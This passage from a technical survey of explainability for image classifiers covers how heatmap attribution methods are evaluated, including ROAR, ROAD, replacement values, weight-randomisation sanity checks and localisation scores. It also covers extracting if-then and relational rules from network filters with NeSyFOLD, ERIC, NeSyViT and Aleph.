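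More fundamentally, ROAR doesn't test the classifier that the heatmaps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the accuracy of a series of retrained networks is better evidence of which features matter in the dataset than of which ones the original classifier uses. For example, a correct heatmap of the Fisher vector classifier highlights the copyright tag. A new classifier trained on pictures without the tag could learn the shape of a horse instead, and its accuracy might barely fall. ROAR would then score the heatmap poorly, even though it was right about the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a piece of information is removed.

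### The shape of the hole

Retraining also creates a new source of error, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, an extra cue that *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good heatmap highlights leaves a hole where the object was, so the retrained network can give the right answer from the hole alone. The heatmap then looks useless because accuracy stays high.

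Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this effect is very large. They trained a network on only the masks, black-and-white images showing which pixels a method would remove. The network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 per cent for one trained on the full pictures.

They describe the problem with an identity from information theory:

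I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the picture after replacement, C is the class and M is the mask. I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side determines what accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the removed region. The third cancels the second only to the extent that the removed region is hard to find in the picture. If a flat colour marks every removed pixel, x′ reveals M completely, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

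So the replacement should be hard to recognise. Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

new value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12 + a little random noise

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the program adds noise. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

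When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, eight attribution methods ranked differently depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The new replacement raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. The researchers dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

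ROAD takes little enough computation for everyday use, and it tests the original classifier. But a correlation of about 0.6 leaves a good deal of disagreement, and two tests can agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) suggests that this bias favors smooth maps. Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR than the researchers' own method, and they suspected this was because its maps were smoother. The difference disappeared when they smoothed their own maps.

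### Realistic replacements

A generative model can fill in the removed part of an image with realistic content, which is called inpainting. The drawbacks are that a second large network has to run at every step for every image, and that the filled-in content depends on what is likely under that network.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) explains why a realistic filling can make the test misleading. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a faithful heatmap highlights the snow. When the program removes that snow, the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The score doesn't change, so the heatmap appears to be wrong. If the program removes the dog instead, the filling is probably snow again, which gives the classifier more evidence for a husky. Inpainting therefore works only if the classifier ignores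 the background, and whether it does is one of the things a heatmap should help people find out.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) mentions another option, which is to fill the removed region with pixels from a paired source image. If someone has edited a photograph, for example, the unedited original can supply the same region without the edit. This leaves no flat patch and doesn't require guessing what belongs there, but every test picture needs a suitable partner, and most photographs don't have one.

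### How the replacement value changes the winner

Picard and colleagues also tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They compared 11 replacement values using more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. The values included random noise, single colours such as black or the mean, local averages or shuffled pixels, and versions that keep part of the picture's frequency content. They used more than 2,000 pictures for the deletion test on ResNet-50.

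The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement value, so a researcher could choose a value that made a favoured method look good. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but worryingly, this was because on average 80 per cent of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the training distribution, measured by distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal features. An insertion test begins with a picture made entirely of replacement values, so it favours methods that make the picture look normal in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from pictures that were still fairly normal.

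Researchers have proved that, even for a linear classifier, the best order in which to rank pixels depends on how the test changes them. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's value times its weight, so integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion give the best possible order. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the score by the noise times the weight. The pixel's own value then no longer matters, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best order.

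For example, suppose one pixel has the value 0.1 and the weight 5, and another has the value 0.9 and the weight 1. Setting them to zero changes the score by 0.5 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by 2.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. Each result is correct for its own way of changing the pixels, just as each integrated gradients result is correct for its own starting picture.

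None of the 11 replacement values both removed information well and kept pictures close to the training data. Even when a picture consisted entirely of replacement values, the network usually predicted some class with confidence. Picard and colleagues therefore optimised an image for each network to bring the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better compromise, but the optimisation must be repeated for every classifier and may not find the best image.

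Other experiments show less sensitivity to the replacement value. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* compares three methods on one convolutional network, using noise, black and blur as replacements. The methods rank in the same order each time, but their scores change a lot. The best method's insertion-minus-deletion score is 0.466 with black and 0.261 with blur. A large difference between methods can probably persist when the replacement value changes, but a small one often won't if many methods have similar scores.

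The best-scoring method, Ra-NEM, is a network trained to produce heatmaps with good insertion and deletion curves. It averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It was trained with both replacement values used in the test, which may explain part of its lead. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, raise a similar concern about a different method, which steers its calculation with a reward trained on its own test score. In that method's own experiments, it keeps 96 to 99 per cent of its best score when the steering is off.

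### Breast MRI

Attention masking avoids replacement values in a vision transformer. It blocks selected patches in the attention calculation, so the network computes its answer without them. The method needs no retraining, but it works only for transformers.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with three kinds of replacement on breast MRI scans. Their data consisted of 1,022 scans of single breasts with the labels "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", of which 116 served as the test set. The classifier processed each scan as a series of slices and was right in 57 per cent of test cases. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods by removing patches in steps of 5 per cent. These are some of their deletion areas, where lower is better:

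| Heatmap | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights with gradients so that the map depends on the class. It ranks just ahead of Grad-CAM with black patches and just behind it with white ones. The confidence intervals of these two methods overlap in every column, so this switch is weak evidence that rankings depend on the replacement, although Poolpol and colleagues present such changes as evidence of that. The comparison with random order is more informative. With black patches, the best heatmap beats a random one by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking,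 the best heatmaps beat random by 0.176. Someone who tested only with black patches might conclude that all the heatmaps were worthless.

The researchers also point out that comparing Grad-CAM with plain attention rollout is unfair, because rollout gives the same map for every class while Grad-CAM's map depends on the class being explained. To compare them on equal terms, they averaged each class-specific method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area under attention masking then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Using class information seems to account for much of Grad-CAM's advantage. But the averaged version also used the absolute values of gradients instead of only the positive ones, which may have contributed to the rise.

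### Scrambling the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the picture. If a heatmap shows what the network has learned, it should look different after that learning is removed.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the final layer and working down to the first. After each stage they computed new heatmaps and compared them with the originals. In a second experiment they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

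Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed in both experiments. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, and from a version of Grad-CAM that uses it for finer detail, barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. Even with random weights, guided backpropagation produced a crisp outline of the bird in the photograph. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. They can look convincing because the edges in a photograph often belong to the object.

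For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird remained visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers. The rank correlation stayed high if they ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to zero almost at once if they included them. The method's last step multiplies the gradients by the change in each pixel, which carries the shapes in the picture into the heatmap even when the gradients are meaningless. Someone who views the map without signs could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

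The test can expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it proves little. A method that used the weights only to generate random speckles would pass, because its map would change completely every time the weights changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues described shortcomings of scrambling from the top down in 2023, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in 2024. One difficulty is that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. A filter that responded strongly to the bird's head still does, and it may still have a large effect on the now meaningless output. A faithful heatmap can therefore still highlight the head, so some similarity between the maps before and after scrambling does not prove that the method is unfaithful.

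The same point applies to heatmaps computed from feature maps alone, without the class score, such as Eigen-CAM. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these heatmaps hardly change when the final classifying layers are randomized. They may still show reasonably well what the filters respond to, but they can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

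### Scoring against annotated regions

Many image collections come with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around objects. Using these as the correct answer for a heatmap is convenient because it requires no edited pictures or retraining. Drawing them takes a lot of work, but people have already done it for the standard collections.

The simplest localisation score is the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of the heatmap lies inside the annotated region. Another score is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the region. A high share is easy to reach when the object is large, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also divide it by the region's share of the picture. If 60 per cent of the heatmap lies in a box that covers 20 per cent of the picture, the result is 3, while a uniform heatmap gets 1. Intersection over union keeps only the part of the heatmap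 above a chosen threshold and divides its overlap with the region by the area that the two cover together.

These scores measure whether the heatmap finds the object, which tests faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A heatmap that correctly highlights the road loses points because the road lies outside the box. The horse example is more extreme, because a heatmap that correctly highlights the tag could score zero, while an unfaithful one that highlights the horse's outline would score very well. Localisation scores are therefore least reliable when the classifier uses a shortcut, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

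A heatmap can also do well without any connection to the classifier. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a blob in the centre of every picture is a strong baseline.

### Detectors of AI-made images

Kuturin and colleagues tested heatmaps against such competitors. They built a detector for AI-made photographs in online shop reviews, using 169,751 real pictures and 16,776 generated ones. Their strongest first model scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out pictures, but it was mostly recognising file formats, because the real pictures were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When they converted the generated test pictures to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

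After repairing the detector, they tested 17 heatmaps on 200 real photographs with a local AI edit and 60 fully generated pictures. Two of the 17, a centre blob and an edge map, ignore the detector. For each heatmap, a program blurred the highlighted regions in order of importance. The heatmap passed if this lowered the detector's score clearly more than using a random heatmap did. Twelve passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated pictures. Methods that hide parts of the picture, such as RISE and occlusion, did best, and attention rollout came third. No version of Grad-CAM passed on either set.

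No heatmap beat the random one on an earlier version of the detector, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. That detector's output hardly varied, so heatmaps had little to explain. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of attribution methods holds only for the detector it was tested on. It may also hold only for the replacement value used. On the earlier detector, switching from blur to the mean colour reversed the result for their own family of region-based heatmaps, and they didn't repeat that check on the repaired detector.

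The edited photographs came with masks of the region that the editing tool was meant to change, so the researchers could also compute localisation scores. Apart from RISE, which was scored on only five pictures, the edge map did best in the pointing game with 65 per cent, ahead of occlusion with 60.5 per cent and the centre blob with 56 per cent. On a second score, which treats every pixel as a separate decision, the centre blob reached 0.462 and occlusion only 0.256, although occlusion had passed the blurring test and the blob had not. One of the researchers' own methods also passed the blurring test but scored below random on this second measure. The masks are imprecise because the editing tools also changed pixels outside them, but that can hardly explain why a map made without the detector scores higher than most of the maps that use it.

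### "Why this?" and "why this and not that?"

All the tests so far treat a heatmap as an explanation of why the classifier chose one class, such as "husky". A user may also want to know why it chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu", and the same pixels may be useless for explaining that, because features such as the general shape of a dog support both breeds.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose separate scores for the two questions. For a choice between classes A and B, they start from a heatmap of what favours B over A. A program blackens the highlighted pixels in steps from 10 to 90 per cent, and the score is the area under the curve of

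f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α)

where x_α is the picture without the top share α of pixels, and f_A and f_B are the probabilities of the two classes. A high value is good, because removing the evidence for B should leave A further ahead.

Suppose the classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.6 and "shih-tzu" 0.3. If a heatmap for "shih-tzu" covers the whole dog, removing the highlighted region might reduce these to 0.1 and 0.05. The heatmap would pass an ordinary deletion test because the probability of "shih-tzu" fell sharply, but the difference between the two classes would be only 0.05. If the heatmap covers only the features that favour "shih-tzu", removing them might leave probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, a difference of 0.6.

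Three further scores involve groups of classes. The score for "why a car?" is the average fall in probability over all kinds of car. The score for "why a car and not a truck?" averages the fall for cars and the rise for trucks. The score for "why a sports car and not another car?" averages the fall for sports cars and the rise for the other cars in the group.

Elisha and colleagues applied these scores to ten combinations of method and network type, on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, using three image collections. Iterated integrated attributions, an extension of integrated gradients that three of the paper's four authors helped develop, came first throughout. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 25.1 on the choice between two classes, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM, 15.9 for SHAP and 13.5 for integrated gradients. The new scores measure something different from the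 ordinary deletion test, but so far they rank the methods similarly. On the same network, the deletion test also put iterated integrated attributions first, Grad-CAM in the middle, and SHAP and integrated gradients last.

They also have the replacement problem, since the main results use black pixels, although Elisha and colleagues report the same trends with blur and noise. Their conclusion that group explanations are easier to get right than single-class explanations is doubtful. They base it on higher numbers for two of the group scores, but the formulas average different quantities, so a higher number doesn't mean a better heatmap.

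## Extracting rules from a network's filters

Two teapot classifiers can have identical heatmaps even though one needs both a spout and a handle and the other accepts either. An if-then rule can express that difference, and can also show that a label depended on something being absent. NeSyFOLD, the method of Padalkar and colleagues, learns such rules from the filters in a network's last convolutional layer. It converts each filter's response to a picture into a one or a zero, records the results in a table with one row per picture, and passes the table to a program that learns rules.

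### Turning feature maps into ones and zeros

NeSyFOLD first reduces each feature map to its norm, a single number for how strongly the filter responded overall:

norm = √(sum of the squared activations in the map)

A map with the activations 3, 4, 0 and 0 has a norm of 5. The program computes the norms for all training pictures and then sets a threshold for each filter:

θ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

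Each filter's threshold is a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of its own norms, and Padalkar and colleagues chose the weights 0.6 and 0.7. A filter counts as active in a picture if its norm for that picture is above its threshold.

Suppose a network tells bathrooms from bedrooms and has three filters. Filter 1 responds to washbasins, filter 2 to beds and filter 3 to windows. These are their norms for six pictures:

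| Picture | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Ones and zeros | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 0 1 | bathroom |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 0 0 | bathroom |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 1 0 1 | bathroom |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 1 1 1 | bedroom |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 1 0 | bedroom |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 0 1 | bedroom |

Filters 1 and 3 both have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, so their threshold is 3.6 + 2.1 = 5.7. Filter 2 has a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation, so its threshold is 4.5. Picture 4 shows a bedroom with a washbasin, and in picture 6 the bed is mostly out of the frame.

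### Default rules with exceptions

FOLD-SE-M learns the rules. It is a version of an algorithm for tabular data that Wang and Gupta introduced in *FOLD-SE* (2022), and it produces default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. For example, a bird flies unless it is a penguin.

To find a rule for "bathroom", the program looks for a condition that holds for many bathrooms and few bedrooms. "Filter 1 is active" holds for all three bathrooms and for one bedroom, picture 4. ("Filter 2 is inactive" would do equally well, with picture 6 as its one mistake.) Suppose the program picks the first condition. It then swaps the roles of the two classes and looks for a condition that picks out picture 4 but none of the three bathrooms. "Filter 2 is active" does this, so the result is:

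- bathroom if filter 1 is active, unless exception 1 applies
- exception 1 applies if filter 2 is active
- otherwise bedroom

Filter 3 doesn't appear because it doesn't help. Naming the filters is a separate step. Once they are named, the first two lines mean that a picture shows a bathroom if it contains a washbasin and no bed.

Two settings keep the rule set short. One limits the ratio of wrong to right pictures that a default may cover, and the other sets the minimum number of training pictures a rule must cover. *FOLD-SE* reports that the number of rules stays small however large the dataset is. But that claim is about tables with meaningful columns, and the image rule sets described below are sometimes long.

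The program checks the rules from the top and stops at the first one whose conditions are met, so a rule can be misleading when read without those above it. A separate logic interpreter can list the conditions that led to a given picture's label.

### Comparison with ERIC

The main baseline for NeSyFOLD is ERIC, an earlier system by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020). ERIC also treats each filter as on or off, but its norm is the sum of the absolute activations and its threshold is the mean. It then fits a decision tree to the network's own labels and turns each path through the tree into a rule. If "A and B" and "A and not B" both lead to "street", ERIC merges them into "street if A".

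ERIC does not change the network. It can also chain rules through several convolutional layers, although Townsend and colleagues found that this loses more information. On test pictures of desert roads, driveways and forest roads, the network classified 90.2 per cent correctly, and ERIC's 31 rules classified 81.6 per cent correctly.

Padalkar and colleagues compared the two systems on indoor scenes, road scenes and German traffic signs. All their networks were versions of VGG16, an older convolutional design. These are some of the results, with size measured as the total number of conditions in the rules:

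| Pictures | Network's accuracy | ERIC: agreement fidelity | ERIC: conditions | NeSyFOLD: agreement fidelity | NeSyFOLD: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 indoor scenes | 0.97 | 0.89 | 52 | 0.93 | 28 |
| 3 indoor scenes | 0.94 | 0.82 | 118 | 0.85 | 49 |
| 5 indoor scenes | 0.85 | 0.65 | 171 | 0.67 | 131 |
| 10 indoor scenes | 0.70 | 0.39 | 208 | 0.46 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.73 | 626 | 0.75 | 418 |

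NeSyFOLD's rule sets are clearly shorter than ERIC's. Its lead in fidelity is less certain, because ERIC's code is proprietary and Padalkar and colleagues had to copy ERIC's figures from earlier papers. For five scenes and for traffic signs, the lead is only 0.02, which is less than the variation between NeSyFOLD's runs.

NeSyFOLD's rules match the network's labels closely with two scene classes, but with ten they give a different label for more than half of the pictures, and their accuracy is 0.42 compared with the network's 0.70. Some of this drop in agreement is expected, because two systems guessing at random agree about half the time with two equally common classes and a tenth of the time with ten. But even after correcting for chance, agreement falls from 86 per cent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement with two classes to 40 per cent with ten.

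### What thresholding throws away

In the example table, pictures 1 and 3 have the same row of ones and zeros, although filter 1 responded much more strongly to picture 1. The network's upper layers can use that difference, but the rules can't. If the network labelled picture 1 "bathroom" and picture 3 "bedroom", any rule set would give at least one of them a different label from the network's.

Thresholding also exaggerates small differences. With a threshold of 5.7, a washbasin is recorded as absent at a norm of 5.6 and present at 5.8. The position of the response is already lost when the norm is computed, so a washbasin on the left and one on the right give the same number.

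Padalkar and colleagues argue that the loss grows with the number of classes because more filters have to represent them, and each filter loses information when its output is reduced to a one or a zero. The kind of class probably matters too. A bed is often enough to separate a bedroom from a bathroom, but the ten-scene set includes offices, home offices and conference rooms, which contain much the same furniture. Fidelity is also higher for 43 traffic signs than for five rooms, which supports this. Padalkar and colleagues suggest the reason is that signs have well-defined edges.

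For the ten-scene result, the researchers extracted rules only from the 10 per cent of training pictures in each class that the network was most confident about, because the filters had learned these scenes poorly. The rule learner therefore saw few borderline cases, which may have lowered fidelity on ordinary test pictures, so the figure of 0.46 doesn't isolate the effect of having ten classes.

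### Training the network to suit the rules

One remedy is to change the network so that fewer filters matter. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, add a penalty during training. For each class, a program adds up every filter's activations over the pictures of that class and calls the K strongest filters the elite. The penalty for a picture is

penalty = λ × Σⱼ sⱼ × Aⱼ

Aⱼ is the average activation of filter j in the picture, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor sⱼ is 0 for the elite filters of the picture's class. For any other filter, it is the filter's total for that class divided by the total of the weakest elite filter. If the weakest elite filter has a total of 100, a filter with a total of 80 gets a factor of 0.8 and one with a total of 10 gets 0.1. The penalty is therefore heaviest for filters that narrowly missed being elite, so training widens the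 gap between them and the elite filters.

Kasioumis and colleagues tested this with decision-tree rules. On three kinds of road scene, the number of different filters in the rules fell from 44 to 12, while agreement fidelity rose from 82 to 90 per cent. On six kinds of animal, the number of filters fell from 54 to 26 and fidelity rose from 58 to 73 per cent. The networks' own accuracy did not fall.

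Elite BackProp also shortened NeSyFOLD's rules. For the 43 traffic signs, it cut them from 418 conditions to 99 and raised fidelity from 0.75 to 0.85. The gain in fidelity is less reliable than the reduction in length, because fidelity varied widely over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13. For two indoor scenes, the rules shrank from 28 conditions to 12 and fidelity stayed at 0.93.

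Elite BackProp retrains the network, so the rules describe a different network from the original. Two networks that are each 98 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 4 per cent of pictures, and they may rely on different features even where they agree. Someone who wants to know why a classifier already in use mislabelled a picture can't assume that rules from the retrained version explain the error.

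Elite BackProp reduces the number of filters that matter, but their outputs still vary continuously. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, blame the loss of accuracy on thresholding these outputs after training. They train the filters to give nearly binary outputs from the start, using the quantity

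z = 1 / (1 + e^−(norm − θ))

which is close to 0 far below the threshold and close to 1 far above it. In the example table, filter 1 has a z of 0.99 for picture 1 and 0.57 for picture 3, and both round to 1. An extra term in the training loss pushes z towards 1 for a few filters assigned to the picture's class and towards 0 for all others. After training, few values should be left near 0.5, so rounding does less damage.

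Across seven image datasets, the best version's rules averaged 87 per cent accuracy, 87 per cent fidelity and 17 conditions, compared with 78 per cent, 80 per cent and 36 conditions for NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp. The best version assigned filters to classes at random before this training began, and it did better than a version that chose the filters already responding most strongly. The filters came to respond to relevant objects, such as toilets and sinks for bathrooms. However, the new training method made the filters specialise in this way, so the result does not show how an ordinary network recognises a bathroom.

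Another version left out the usual classification loss. The network's labels were then no more accurate than random guesses, at 33 per cent for three classes and 10 per cent for ten. Rules extracted from its filters were still 79 per cent accurate on average, but they agreed with the network on only 24 per cent of pictures. A rule set can therefore be accurate without explaining the classifier's labels.

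FOLD-SE-M must have learned from the correct labels, because rules fitted to the network's labels could hardly have been so much more accurate than those labels. The same is probably true of the original NeSyFOLD results, since the 2025 experiments reuse NeSyFOLD's extraction step. ERIC instead fits its rules to the network's labels, including the wrong ones. Fitting to the correct labels does not favor rules that reproduce the network's mistakes, and the resulting rules may agree with the network mainly because both are often right.

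### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no filters in its last layers, so Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, add a substitute. Their system, NeSyViT, removes the final classification layer and feeds the class token into 128 new units, each with an output between 0 and 1. Training then has three aims: pictures of the same class should get similar outputs, most outputs should be close to 0, and few should lie in between 0 and 1. For the last aim, the loss includes the entropy of each output z,

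−[z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z)]

which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. After training, a program rounds the outputs and FOLD-SE-M learns the rules.

For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules with one condition each reached 99 per cent accuracy:

- bedroom if there is a bed
- otherwise bathroom if there is no water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range
- otherwise kitchen if there is a refrigerator

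The second rule makes no sense without the first. The units' names are also unreliable. Padalkar and Gupta found that the "bed" unit responded consistently to beds, but the other two responded to mixtures of features.

On the same seven sets of pictures, NeSyViT averaged 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 93 per cent for an ordinary vision transformer. The rules may not be the reason for the difference, because the ordinary transformer didn't have the training term that groups pictures by class, and that term might also improve a conventional classifier.

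The short rules also explain less than they seem to. They use 3 different units for three classes, 12 for ten indoor scenes and 44 for 43 traffic signs, or about one unit per class. This is partly by design, since Padalkar and Gupta want each unit to respond mainly to one class. A rule such as "bedroom if unit 106 is active" then means little more than "bedroom if the network has recognised a bedroom". The network mostly tells the classes apart in layers below the rules, which remain unexplained.

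Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, say that NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT both approximate the decisions of an already trained network. This is true of the basic form of NeSyFOLD, but in NeSyViT the rules are the final step of a newly trained classifier. Padalkar and Gupta compare NeSyViT's accuracy with that of the ordinary transformer but do not report agreement fidelity.

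The ten indoor scenes allow a comparison of all these systems:

| System | Change to the original network | Accuracy of the rules | Agreement fidelity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | none | 0.36 | 0.39 | 208 |
| NeSyFOLD | none before extraction | 0.42 | 0.46 | 131 |
| NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp | retrained | 0.44 | 0.49 | 65 |
| Nearly binary filters | trained with an extra loss term | 0.61 | 0.63 | 29 |
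| NeSyViT | last layer replaced, network retrained | 0.94 | not reported | 14 |

The rules become shorter and more accurate as the researchers change the network more, although NeSyViT also benefits from starting with a different kind of network. Only the first two rows cover a classifier that someone else might already be using, and their rules match its predictions on fewer than half of the pictures.

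### Fitting rules to an untouched network

Stan and colleagues recommend extracting rules from a trained network when its decisions need explaining and it can't be retrained. They warn that the rules can diverge from the network they are supposed to describe. About 29 per cent of the studies in their review extract symbolic knowledge from trained networks. This line of work has levelled off since 2020, while work on methods that build symbols into training or into the network itself has grown.

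*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a recent method that leaves the network unchanged. A program scores each rule set in a population by its agreement fidelity, then recombines and alters the best ones over many generations. It also counts the conditions in each rule set, so it can offer a range of compromises between agreement and length. If the original training data are no longer available, the program draws random values for each input and uses the network's labels for those instead.

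Kodavanti and colleagues tested NeuroRule with a small network on medical tables about breast cancer, heart failure and diabetes. Unlike a named column in such a table, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so for an image classifier the method would need a table of filter responses, as in NeSyFOLD. Its rules could use different cut-offs for the same filter, which might preserve some of the information that a single threshold loses. Drawing random inputs would be less useful, because random pixel values produce noise instead of photographs.

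## Rules about how parts are arranged

NeSyFOLD's rules can express that a picture contains a washbasin and no bed, but not where the washbasin is. Such rules can't distinguish two classes that contain the same parts in different arrangements. A correct face and a scrambled one, for example, both have two eyes, a nose and a mouth. A heatmap can highlight the nose and the mouth in either picture, but it can't express that the nose has to be above the mouth. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2020) gives the similar example of a tower, whose windows are above each other, and a bungalow, whose windows are side by side.

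Relational rules describe how parts are arranged relative to each other. Researchers at the University of Bamberg, including Rabold and Finzel, have developed several ways to learn such rules from a trained classifier. All of them use inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logic rules from positive and negative examples plus background facts.

### How Aleph learns a rule

Suppose someone wants to explain a classifier's label "correct face". The positive examples are the pictures to which the classifier gave that label, rightly or wrongly, and the negative examples are the other pictures. Background facts describe each picture, for example "picture 1 contains a nose". *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) defines the task as finding a set of rules H that meets two conditions:

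- B ∧ H ⊨ e for every positive example e
- B ∧ H ⊭ e for every negative example e

B stands for the background facts, ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "logically implies". Together, the facts and the rules must imply the label for every positive example and for no negative example.

The Bamberg researchers mainly use Aleph, a general-purpose ILP program that goes back to a project at Oxford in 1993. Srinivasan, in *The Aleph Manual*, describes its basic procedure in four steps:

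1. Pick a positive example. If none is left, stop.
2. Build the most specific rule that fits this example, with every relevant background fact about it as a condition.
3. Look for a more general rule by keeping only some of these conditions, and choose the one with the best score.
4. Add that rule to the rule set, drop the positive examples it covers, and return to step 1.

In an example with five pictures of faces, the background facts state only which parts each picture contains and which part is above which. In picture 3, the program that locates the parts missed the mouth.

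| Picture | Top | Middle | Bottom | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two eyes | nose | mouth | correct |
| 2 | two eyes | nose | mouth | correct |
| 3 | two eyes | nose | nothing found | correct |
| 4 | two eyes | mouth | nose | scrambled |
| 5 | nose and eye | eye | mouth | scrambled |

Aleph picks picture 1. The most specific rule lists many conditions: there are two eyes, a nose and a mouth, both eyes are above the nose and the mouth, and the nose is above the mouth. Aleph then tries shorter selections from this list. By default, it scores each selection by the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative ones, and accepts only selections that cover no negative examples.

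"The nose is above the mouth" covers pictures 1 and 2 but also picture 5. "An eye is above the nose" covers all three correct faces but also picture 4. Together, the two conditions cover pictures 1 and 2 and neither scrambled face, so they become the rule.

Aleph now drops pictures 1 and 2 and picks picture 3. Every fact about picture 3 is also true of picture 4, so no rule can cover picture 3 without also covering picture 4. In such cases, Aleph adds the example itself to the result, as Rabold (2024) explains in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*. The result then lists picture 3 as a correct face without explaining why.

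### Swapping parts of a single picture

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* introduced LIME-Aleph, an early version for single pictures. LIME first selects the few regions that matter most for the label. A program then records the colour of each region and the spatial relations between them. To create more examples, it swaps two regions and runs the classifier again. The altered picture becomes a positive example if the score is still high enough, and a negative one otherwise. The program repeats this for every recorded relation, and Aleph learns a rule from the examples.

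The researchers tried this on artificial pictures of coloured squares in an eight-by-eight grid. A small convolutional network had learned to recognise, with 93.47 per cent accuracy, pictures in which a green square is to the left of a blue one. For one such picture, the researchers let LIME select three cells, enough for both squares and one piece of background. Aleph received three positive and four negative examples, including the original picture, and learned a single rule, which requires a green square to the left of a blue one and places no condition on the background.

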